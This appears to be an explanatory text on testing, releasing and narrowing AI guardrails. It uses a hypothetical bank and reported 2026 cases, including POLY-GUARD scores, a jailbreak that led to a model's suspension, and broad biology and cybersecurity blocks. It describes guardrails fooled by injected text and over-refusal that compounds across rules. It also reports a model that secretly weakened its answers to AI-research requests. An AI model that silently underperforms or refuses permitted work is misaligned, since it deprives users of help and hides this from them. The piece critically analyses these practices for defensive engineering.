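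Later tests, such as Lei and colleagues' test of assistants with a limited scope, cover whole subjects. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight areas: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation.

They built the test from published rules:

1. A software agent collected more than 150 policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies.
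2. GPT-4o helped to extract more than 1,000 rules from them, sorted into over 400 kinds of risk.
3. Language models with little or no safety training wrote requests and statements that broke each rule.
4. The researchers had each of these rewritten as a harmless text on the same topic.

The last step supplies near-boundary benign examples, which makes the test harder than ordinary traffic. The next table gives results for finance. Kang and colleagues' table lists F1 and the share of harmful items caught. If half the items are harmful, those two figures determine the false positive rate:

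false positive rate = 2 × share caught / F1 − share caught − 1

For Granite Guardian, this gives 2 × 0.860 / 0.904 − 0.860 − 1 = 0.043, or 4.3%. The rates in the last column are approximate because the published scores are rounded and may be averages over several kinds of risk.

| Guardrail | F1 | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B), from IBM | 90.4 | 86.0% | 4.3% |
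| WildGuard, from AllenAI | 86.5 | 77.1% | 1.2% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 85.9 | 75.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 2, from Meta | 64.6 | 82.8% | 74% |
| Bedrock Guardrail, from Amazon | 64.1 | 53.0% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4, from Meta | 58.5 | 60.6% | 47% |

Granite Guardian has the best F1 score, but LLM Guard wrongly blocks about a tenth as many harmless items. If these rates applied to the bank's 40 harmful and 160 legitimate gambling requests a month, Granite Guardian would miss about six harmful requests and block about seven legitimate ones, while LLM Guard would miss about ten and block about one. The choice depends on how much harm a missed request does.

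A guardrail that blocked everything would score 66.7 in finance, and only six of the 19 guardrails scored higher. Most of the others missed too many harmful items, and Azure Content Safety, a Microsoft service, caught none. Kang and colleagues found that guardrails tend to let harmful items through rather than block harmless ones, so Llama Guard 2 is an exception here.

A guardrail's size was a poor guide to its quality. In finance, IBM's 3B model did better than its 5B model, which scored 85.0. Guardrails were more reliable on conversations than on single requests, but most could still be fooled by text added to confuse them, such as a claim that the risk categories had changed or an unrelated reasoning task.

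Language models wrote the test items, so real customers' questions may be easier or harder. The guardrails tested also date from 2025 or earlier. A bank could use the published test to make a shortlist, then compare the shortlisted products on its own traffic.

### What newer versions gain and lose

Kang and colleagues also compared successive versions of the same guardrail. They found that newer versions cover more kinds of risk but can become worse at some common ones. These are F1 scores for four versions of Llama Guard:

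| Version | Social media messages | EU data protection law | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 33.1 | 16.1 | 23.7 | 61.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 83.5 |

Between versions 2 and 4, the score for social media messages rose by 12.4 points and the score for data protection fell by 58.4. Version 2 caught 60.2% of the data protection violations, and version 4 caught 3.4%. A company that used version 2 to check for privacy breaches would have lost nearly all of that protection by upgrading to version 4.

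The smaller drop in finance is harder to interpret. Version 4 caught fewer violations there, but some operators would call it an improvement because it also cut the share of harmless items wrongly blocked from 74% to 47%.

The bank should therefore test a supplier's upgrade as it would a change made by its own staff, using its release test. It may not be able to choose when the upgrade happens, as with Amazon's automatic updates, so it can run the test every week and compare the results with the previous week's. That way it soon notices if an update has damaged a rule it relies on.

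### Comparing two versions at equal detection

A new version may block fewer legitimate requests only because its threshold is higher, which would also make it miss more harmful requests. To rule this out, the bank can adjust the new version's threshold until both versions catch the same number of harmful requests, and then compare how many legitimate requests each blocks.

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind for a classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the classifier on 16 November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using images that users had uploaded, estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

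The reduction in false alarms must be larger than 48%, because all of the images it no longer flags are harmless, on balance. Its exact size depends on how many of the old tool's flags were correct:

| Images flagged by the old tool | Abusive images among them | False alarms, old tool | False alarms, new tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 420 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 120 | 80% |

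In both invented cases, the new tool flags 520 images instead of 1,000, so reviewers look at about half as many images and find the same number of abusive ones. The share of flags that are correct rises by a factor of 1.92 (1,000 divided by 520), which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse.

Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* says the comparison came from early internal evaluations. The Indian Express (2026) attributes the 48% to tests with partners, but Newsroom America reports the partners' results separately. Reviewers at fal, one of the partners, confirmed that 72% of the images the classifier flagged with high confidence were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. These two figures aren't comparable because confirming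 an image and banning an account are different outcomes, and fal counted only high-confidence flags.

Two versions can also find the same number of harmful requests without finding the same ones. If each finds 100 but only 90 are common to both, the new version misses ten that the old one caught. The bank should list such requests and look for a pattern. Neither version's total includes requests that both miss, so the bank also needs harmful test requests from other sources.

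A model card describes how a model works and how well it performs. OpenAI (2026) published one with separate sections on tests with stored data, tests on live traffic, performance for different demographic groups, and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers. They argue that publishing these details helps people use a classifier effectively and improve it. A bank choosing a text guardrail could ask its supplier for the same information.

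### Silent trial, partial release and rollback

Tests on stored requests can miss faults that appear only in live use, so the bank can release a change in stages. The first stage is a silent trial, in which the bank runs both versions on live requests but acts only on the old version's results. The bank logs both sets of results, and staff read the requests on which they differ.

Over two weeks, the bank would receive about 9,300 requests. If the versions disagree on 1% of them, staff have 93 to read, which is an afternoon's work. They can sort these into four groups:

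| | New version is right | New version is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New version blocks, old version allows | Harm that the update would stop | New false positive |
| New version allows, old version blocks | Customer who would now get an answer | Harm that the update would let through |

During the trial, the assistant keeps giving the harmful answers that the update is meant to stop. A two-week delay may be acceptable for the casino requests if the alternative is releasing a version that could refuse to help people trying to stop gambling. The same delay would be a poor choice for the jailbreak that reveals the answers to identity checks.

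A silent trial also can't show how customers react to a refusal. Some will rephrase a blocked question and others will call the bank. The next stage is a partial release, in which the new version makes the decisions for a small, randomly chosen group of customers. The bank should assign each customer to one version, rather than assigning each request separately, because otherwise a customer could repeat a blocked request until the old version handled it.

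For a large service, a 5% release produces useful figures within a day. If the service gets a million requests a day, the release covers 50,000. A guardrail with a false positive rate of 0.38% would wrongly block about 190 of them, and one with a rate of 0.05% would wrongly block about 25. At the bank, 5% is only 1,000 requests a month, including about eight legitimate questions about gambling. If the new version blocked 12% of those, the bank would expect to see only about one wrongly blocked question a month. A partial release there is mainly useful for checking that the refusal appears correctly, that the support message includes the phone numbers, and that the assistant isn't too slow. The bank has to get its error rates from the release test and the silent trial.

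The bank should decide beforehand what would make it return to the old version, because people who have spent weeks on an update tend to explain away bad results. It might set these conditions:

> Return to the previous version if the support message is missing even once, if replies take more than two seconds longer than before, or if staff confirm five wrongly blocked requests on the same subject in one day.

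A rollback is quick only if the old version is still ready to run. It also restores the old version's gaps, so rolling back the gambling update would let the assistant recommend casinos again. The bank could keep a temporary rule ready to use after a rollback.

The policy and the classifier may need to go back together. A classifier trained on the old definition of gambling might misread the new one, and the bank hasn't tested that combination. A version record prevents this confusion by listing everything that was in use at one time:

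| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 12, replacing 11 |
| Policy | Gambling rule, second draft |
| Classifier and threshold | April model, blocks above 0.80 |
| Reason | Customers asked for illegal casinos |
| Test results | All four sets, with the list of disagreements |
| Approved by | Head of customer service |
| Review date | 1 August |

The log should record the version number beside every verdict. If a customer complains in June about a refusal in April, staff can find the rule that caused it, even if the bank has changed the rule since.

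### Checking that the guardrail runs on all traffic

A guardrail protects less than its test results suggest if some requests never reach it. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, but receives only 90% of the traffic, catches 85.5% of harmful requests overall if they are spread evenly across the traffic. The actual share may be lower, because attackers have a reason to look for the unprotected route.

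Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed one such gap, in which the company's filters neither blocked nor logged contractor traffic. The Next Web reports that the gap affected the classifiers for biological weapons and lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many without checks that could have stopped even a less capable attacker. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers.

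Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human message from the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that staff read the remaining 62 conversations and a sample of 30 from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though the content of a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

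This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little damage, although staff would not have read any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to mark. The eleven-month delay is more worrying. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely to exist.

The lack of alerts could have revealed the fault, because people were deliberately asking for dangerous biological content on those platforms and a working classifier would probably have flagged some of it. But logging was off too, and a log with no alerts looks the same whether nobody has asked for anything harmful or the classifier isn't running.

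The bank can detect requests that bypass the guardrail by planting test messages. Every day, a script uses the website, the mobile app, each partner's app and the test accounts to send a message that the guardrail must block. The script alerts staff if the assistant answers, or if the log has no record of the block. The bank can also compare how many requests the main model answered with how many the guardrail checked. If the totals for a month are 20,000 and 18,000, then 2,000 requests bypassed the guardrail.

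Some exceptions are legitimate, because staff may need to turn off the guardrail to test the model behind it. The version record should list each exception, with the name of the person responsible and an end date.

### How rules add up

The bank may test each new rule carefully and still end up with a guardrail that blocks too much. Suppose it adds 20 rules over two years, and each wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate requests. That is about 40 of the bank's monthly requests per rule, which would be easy to accept each time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a legitimate request gets past all the rules is 0.998 multiplied by itself 20 times:

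combined false positive rate = 1 − 0.998²⁰ = 3.9%

The bank would then block about 780 legitimate requests a month, and the service with a million requests a day would block about 39,000 a day.

Rules often overlap, which lowers the total. The combined rate could range from 0.2%, if all 20 rules blocked exactly the same requests, to 4%, if no request triggered more than one rule. Independent rules would come close to the upper limit because two rules with such low rates rarely block the same request by chance.

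Overlap between rules makes a restriction harder to undo. Suppose two rules each block 40 legitimate requests, and 30 of those are the same. Together they block 50, but deleting either one frees only 10. A maintainer might conclude that the deleted rule did little harm, when the remaining rule is still blocking most of the same requests. To detect the overlap, the bank needs to run every rule on every request and log all the rules that would have blocked it, instead of stopping at the first.

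The effect is strongest when several rules concern the same subject. Suppose the bank has six separate rules on casinos, betting advice, lotteries, prize draws, gambling debts and payment blocks. If each wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate questions about gambling, and the errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.9⁶, or 46.9%, of those questions.

Each of these rules blocks only 16 of the bank's 20,000 monthly requests, or 0.08%, so each would pass a test that allowed 0.2%. Together, however, they now make the assistant refuse nearly half the legitimate questions on a subject the bank chose not to ban. No one decided on this, and it isn't in the policy. The release test should therefore run the new rule together with all the existing ones and report the combined false positive rate for each subject.

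### Appeals and expiry dates

Customers can help find rules that block too much if the refusal message gives them a way to object. The bank could add a button that sends the conversation to staff, who answer the question and record whether the refusal was wrong. Customers should be able to use the button without explaining which rule they think was at fault.

Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate, as figures for banned accounts show. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans between July and December 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3.3% of the number of appeals. But some people who were wrongly banned may not have appealed, some who broke the rules may have, and reviewers can make mistakes. Even fewer people may appeal against a blocked request, because searching for the answer elsewhere is easier than waiting for staff to respond.

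If one in ten of the 19 gambling customers the bank wrongly blocks each month appealed, staff would see about two cases a month. As soon as staff confirm that a refusal was wrong, they should look for other refusals under the same rule. Appeals reveal only wrong refusals, so the bank shouldn't loosen rules based on appeals alone.

An emergency rule needs an expiry date from the start. The bank writes such a rule in a hurry and with little testing, and nobody has a reason to revisit it once the emergency is over. Deleting the rule also feels riskier than keeping it, because whoever deletes it may be blamed for a later incident, while the customers it wrongly blocks mostly go unnoticed.

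Suppose the bank blocks all questions about staff training to stop the jailbreak that reveals its identity checks. It could record the rule like this:

> Block questions about staff training. This is an emergency rule, added on 3 March, that expires on 17 March. The fraud team owns it. It should be replaced when the classifier catches at least 29 of 30 versions of the attack that were not in its training data.

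On 17 March, the owner has to renew, narrow or delete the rule. Before deleting it, the team can switch it to silent mode for a few days if the retrained classifier has passed its test. The rule then records what it would have blocked without blocking it. If it records only legitimate questions, such as one from a customer applying for a job at a branch, the bank can remove it.

A rule that hasn't blocked anything for a month may still be useful. Attackers may have given up because of the rule and could return if the team removes it. The team should run the old attacks against the guardrail without the rule to find out whether another part of the system now stops them.

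The bank also has to decide what happens if the owner misses the date. A rule against an irrelevant or disputed subject can lapse, because an answer about recipes does little damage. A rule that protects customers' savings should stay in force while the system alerts the owner's manager, and each extension should last only a few days so that the rule doesn't become permanent by default.

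## Blocking a whole subject first and narrowing the block later

The bank's emergency rule blocks every question about staff training for two weeks while a team retrains the classifier. Anthropic took the same approach on a much larger scale in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all of biology and a wide range of cybersecurity tasks blocked. It narrowed both restrictions over the following months.

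### The launch on 9 June

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a small group of approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on cybersecurity. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When they flagged a request, the system sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead and told the user.

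Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of biology requests related to weapons. Anthropic said it widened the block because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

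Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many that it knew were harmless. It later explained that refining the safeguards further before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

The classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate among biologists could be much higher. Suppose biologists account for 2,000 of 100,000 sessions, and 90% of their sessions trigger a fallback, compared with 3% of the rest. The total would be 4,740 sessions, or 4.7%, even though the model would be almost useless to biologists. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the rerouting quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers.

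### The safety margin in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, Anthropic blocked clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as requests to find security flaws, which could come from an attacker or a defender. As a safety margin, it also blocked some requests that were probably harmless, and this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

These invented figures for 1,000 requests about computer security show the drawback of a large margin. The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and a lower threshold means a larger margin.

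| Blocks requests that score above | Harmful requests missed, of 20 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 400 |

The first reduction in the threshold stops three more harmful requests and blocks 80 more legitimate ones, or about 27 for each harmful request stopped. The second stops one more harmful request and blocks another 310 legitimate ones. An operator could justify the second reduction if one missed request might lead to an attack on a hospital, but not if it might lead to a spam email. Falling back to a weaker model also makes the trade easier to accept than refusing would, because the 400 users still get an answer.

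A large margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour, and that a minor one unblocks only requests within the margin, which are probably harmless anyway. More serious jailbreaks unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

But as the margin grows, the rules forbid more behaviour that is harmless, so a researcher can more easily report that they have bypassed the safeguards. The company then has to persuade people that the bypass doesn't matter, as Anthropic had to within three days of the launch.

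### The suspension in June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior US officials that his researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the calls that followed between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

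The next evening, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for cooperation and had used the controls as a last resort. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

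Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model release in the industry, since no company can prevent all jailbreaks. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process.

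Anthropic's main factual claim was that the bypass gave attackers no new capabilities. In its tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to produce code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

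If this is correct, the bypass let Amazon's researchers into the safety margin but not much further. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the tests are Anthropic's own and Amazon says it doesn't share details when governments consult it about security risks.

The government seems to have been more concerned about what the model could do than about what Amazon had got from it. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. On this view, a bypass of Fable 5 is more worrying than a bypass of GPT-5.5, even when both produce the same output, because a better bypass of Fable 5 could unlock far more. This is a reasonable argument for urgent testing but a weaker one for withdrawing the model from everyone, since nobody had reported a jailbreak that reached its most dangerous capabilities.

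Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had not raised it with the company.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

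Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reports that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. The security gain may have been small, because blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old safeguards, whose failure had led to the suspension, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

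### The biology revision of 7 August

The biology block remained in place after Fable 5 returned. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task.

Requests about biology are hard to sort into safe and dangerous because the same work can be used to help or to harm. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can also describe dangerous work in the same terms as ordinary research.

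But many biology questions are far from that boundary, and Anthropic started with those. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution, had experts comment on the new rules, used the rules to generate new training data, and then retrained and checked the classifier. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and support doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

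In Anthropic's own testing, the revision reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company's announcement did not give a miss rate, and one can't be calculated from the 85%. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, ten of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all ten harmful requests or only five.

It is also unclear which fallbacks the 85% reduction covers. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but a month later its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If those requests had caused 600 of the 1,000 fallbacks and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by 51%.

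### Later versions

Anthropic relaxed the restrictions again with Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The table shows the changes it announced.

| Date | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, launch | Most requests go to a weaker model | Harmful and ambiguous requests are blocked, with a large safety margin |
| 1 July, return | No announced change | A new classifier blocks Amazon's technique and flags more harmless coding requests |
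| 7 August, revision | About 85% fewer fallbacks, but research still goes to a weaker model | No announced change |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | Research still goes to a weaker model | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |
| 9 November, Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Part of September's reduction came from Anthropic changing the policy to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted the model after Amazon's researchers got it to do that. Fable 5.1 still sent some related work to Opus models, including writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

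Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

Two successive reductions of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity interventions, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only Claude Code and the second also covers two other products. The number of blocks can also fall because users have learned not to ask or have left, since a biologist who gave up on Fable 5 in June no longer triggers any fallbacks.

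### Access for verified users

No classifier can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both send the same request, so Anthropic checks who the user is for this kind of work.

At launch, it planned a programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers, starting within weeks. By 1 September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research, and all the other safeguards stay in place.

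At that point, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. A few days earlier, Anthropic had offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Biologists who took one would still have had their research questions sent to an Opus model.

The Cyber Verification Program does the same for security teams. It first offered Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and by November it also covered Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply to either programme. Enterprise subscribers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code.

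Verification lets a company help people whose requests it would otherwise have to block, but an attacker can steal a verified account or work for a verified organisation. Monitoring can help catch this, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. The checks also have to be thorough. The contractors who used Claude without biological weapons filters until April 2026 had been vetted, but many of them poorly.

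Students, independent researchers and small laboratories abroad will probably find it harder to qualify than large institutions. They may have equally good reasons to ask, but a subject-wide block affects them for longer.

### The hidden limits on AI research

At launch, when Fable 5 detected requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them, it also deliberately weakened its answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document about the model. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

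Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to protect their monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

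The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and show a notice, as with biology and cybersecurity requests, and it would give developers who use the model through their own software a reason for the refusal.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could release a hidden one sooner, aim it more narrowly and affect fewer harmless requests.

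This argument has some merit, because an attacker who gets a notice after every blocked request can keep changing the wording until the notice stops appearing. But the secrecy also makes the restriction's mistakes almost impossible to find. A developer who gets a poor answer about training a medical model may conclude that the approach doesn't work and abandon it. She won't appeal, because she doesn't know that the restriction affected her answer. If Anthropic's estimate of very few false positives had been wrong, its users could not have corrected it.

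Disclosing the limits in a long technical document was not enough, because the weakened answer looked like a normal one. A company can keep its exact rules and thresholds secret and still tell users when a restriction has changed their answer, and it owes them at least that. OpenAI also failed to do this when it switched emotional conversations to a stricter model without announcing it.

A restriction may be unjustified even when it comes with a notice. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic warned that the visible version could produce more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

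### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It had just named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

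Both companies release a restricted model to the public and offer more to selected users. OpenAI's limit seems narrower than Anthropic's original biology block, because it depends on how advanced a request is as well as its subject. For the requests it covers, a refusal is worse for the user than a fallback to a weaker model.

By November, OpenAI also had a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit security flaws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. If OpenAI offers it only to approved customers, the arrangement will look much like Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos.

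### Who gained and who paid

People who had no interest in biology gained most from Anthropic's approach. If the company had waited for the August classifier, they would have got Fable 5 about 59 days later. The suspension took up 19 of those days, so the early launch gave them roughly 40 extra days of use.

The harm the restrictions prevented is harder to estimate. The best evidence concerns cybersecurity. Before the launch, outside researchers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. One of Anthropic's partners sent the model harmful requests as single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

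The case for temporarily blocking biology rests mainly on Anthropic's assessment that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help that was not available elsewhere. If that is right, the block was sensible even though nobody can show that it stopped an attack. But the block withholds only the help that Fable 5 can give and the fallback model can't. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology, honest users lost less from each fallback, but anyone with bad intentions also got a better model, subject to Opus 5's own safeguards.

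The safeguards hindered biologists, doctors and security specialists most, and after 1 July they also hindered ordinary programmers. Goldman reports that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, found them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it could find new jailbreaks and false positives.

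Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a related test of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The second gap is much smaller, but the tests are different, so it doesn't show that the safeguards reduced performance less in version 5.2. Neither test reflects the experience of a virologist, for whom Fable is still mostly unavailable.

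### When a temporary block is likely to be narrowed

Anthropic narrowed the biology block within two months, although it hadn't set a deadline. It had strong reasons to, since it regards biology and medicine as the field where AI can do the most good and wants scientists as customers. Users saw a notice each time the system switched models, so they knew what to complain about, and Anthropic could count the switches. A large share of the blocked requests were also easy to separate from dangerous ones once the rules were detailed enough.

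Google had less reason to hurry to relax its limits on election answers. It extended them to more products before relaxing them in Gemini. Leaving an election question unanswered probably harms Google very little, since the user can click on a search result instead, while a wrong answer can become a scandal.

The rest of Anthropic's biology block may last much longer. Harmless and dangerous requests about virology and toxicology are harder to tell apart by their wording, and the verification programme could reduce the pressure on Anthropic to try. Once large drug companies have access to Mythos, the people still affected will be those with the least influence over Anthropic.

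A company that wants its block to be temporary therefore shouldn't rely on complaints. It can publish how many legitimate requests it blocks and what share of a fixed set of harmful requests it fails to block, and commit to a date for reviewing both figures. Anthropic published reductions in the number of blocks, which show progress but not how many legitimate requests it still blocks.

### A temporary block at the bank

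The bank could also block gambling while it writes and tests its narrower rule, but falling back to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, wouldn't work. A weaker model is safer for biology because it lacks the skill that dangerous research requires, but it could recommend an illegal casino as easily as a stronger model could.

The bank needs a fallback that lacks the harmful information:

> Until 31 March, answer questions about gambling only with text from the bank's published help pages. If no page covers the question, offer to connect the customer with a member of staff. Tell the customer that answers about gambling are temporarily limited. If the customer seems distressed, follow the rule on distress first.

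None of the help pages lists casinos, so the 40 people a month who ask for one get nothing useful. If the pages cover 100 of the 160 legitimate questions, staff have to deal with the other 60, or about two a day, and those questions give the bank real examples for the narrower rule. For a month or two, this arrangement is better than a fixed refusal. The bank can end the restriction early if the new rule passes its release test before 31 March.
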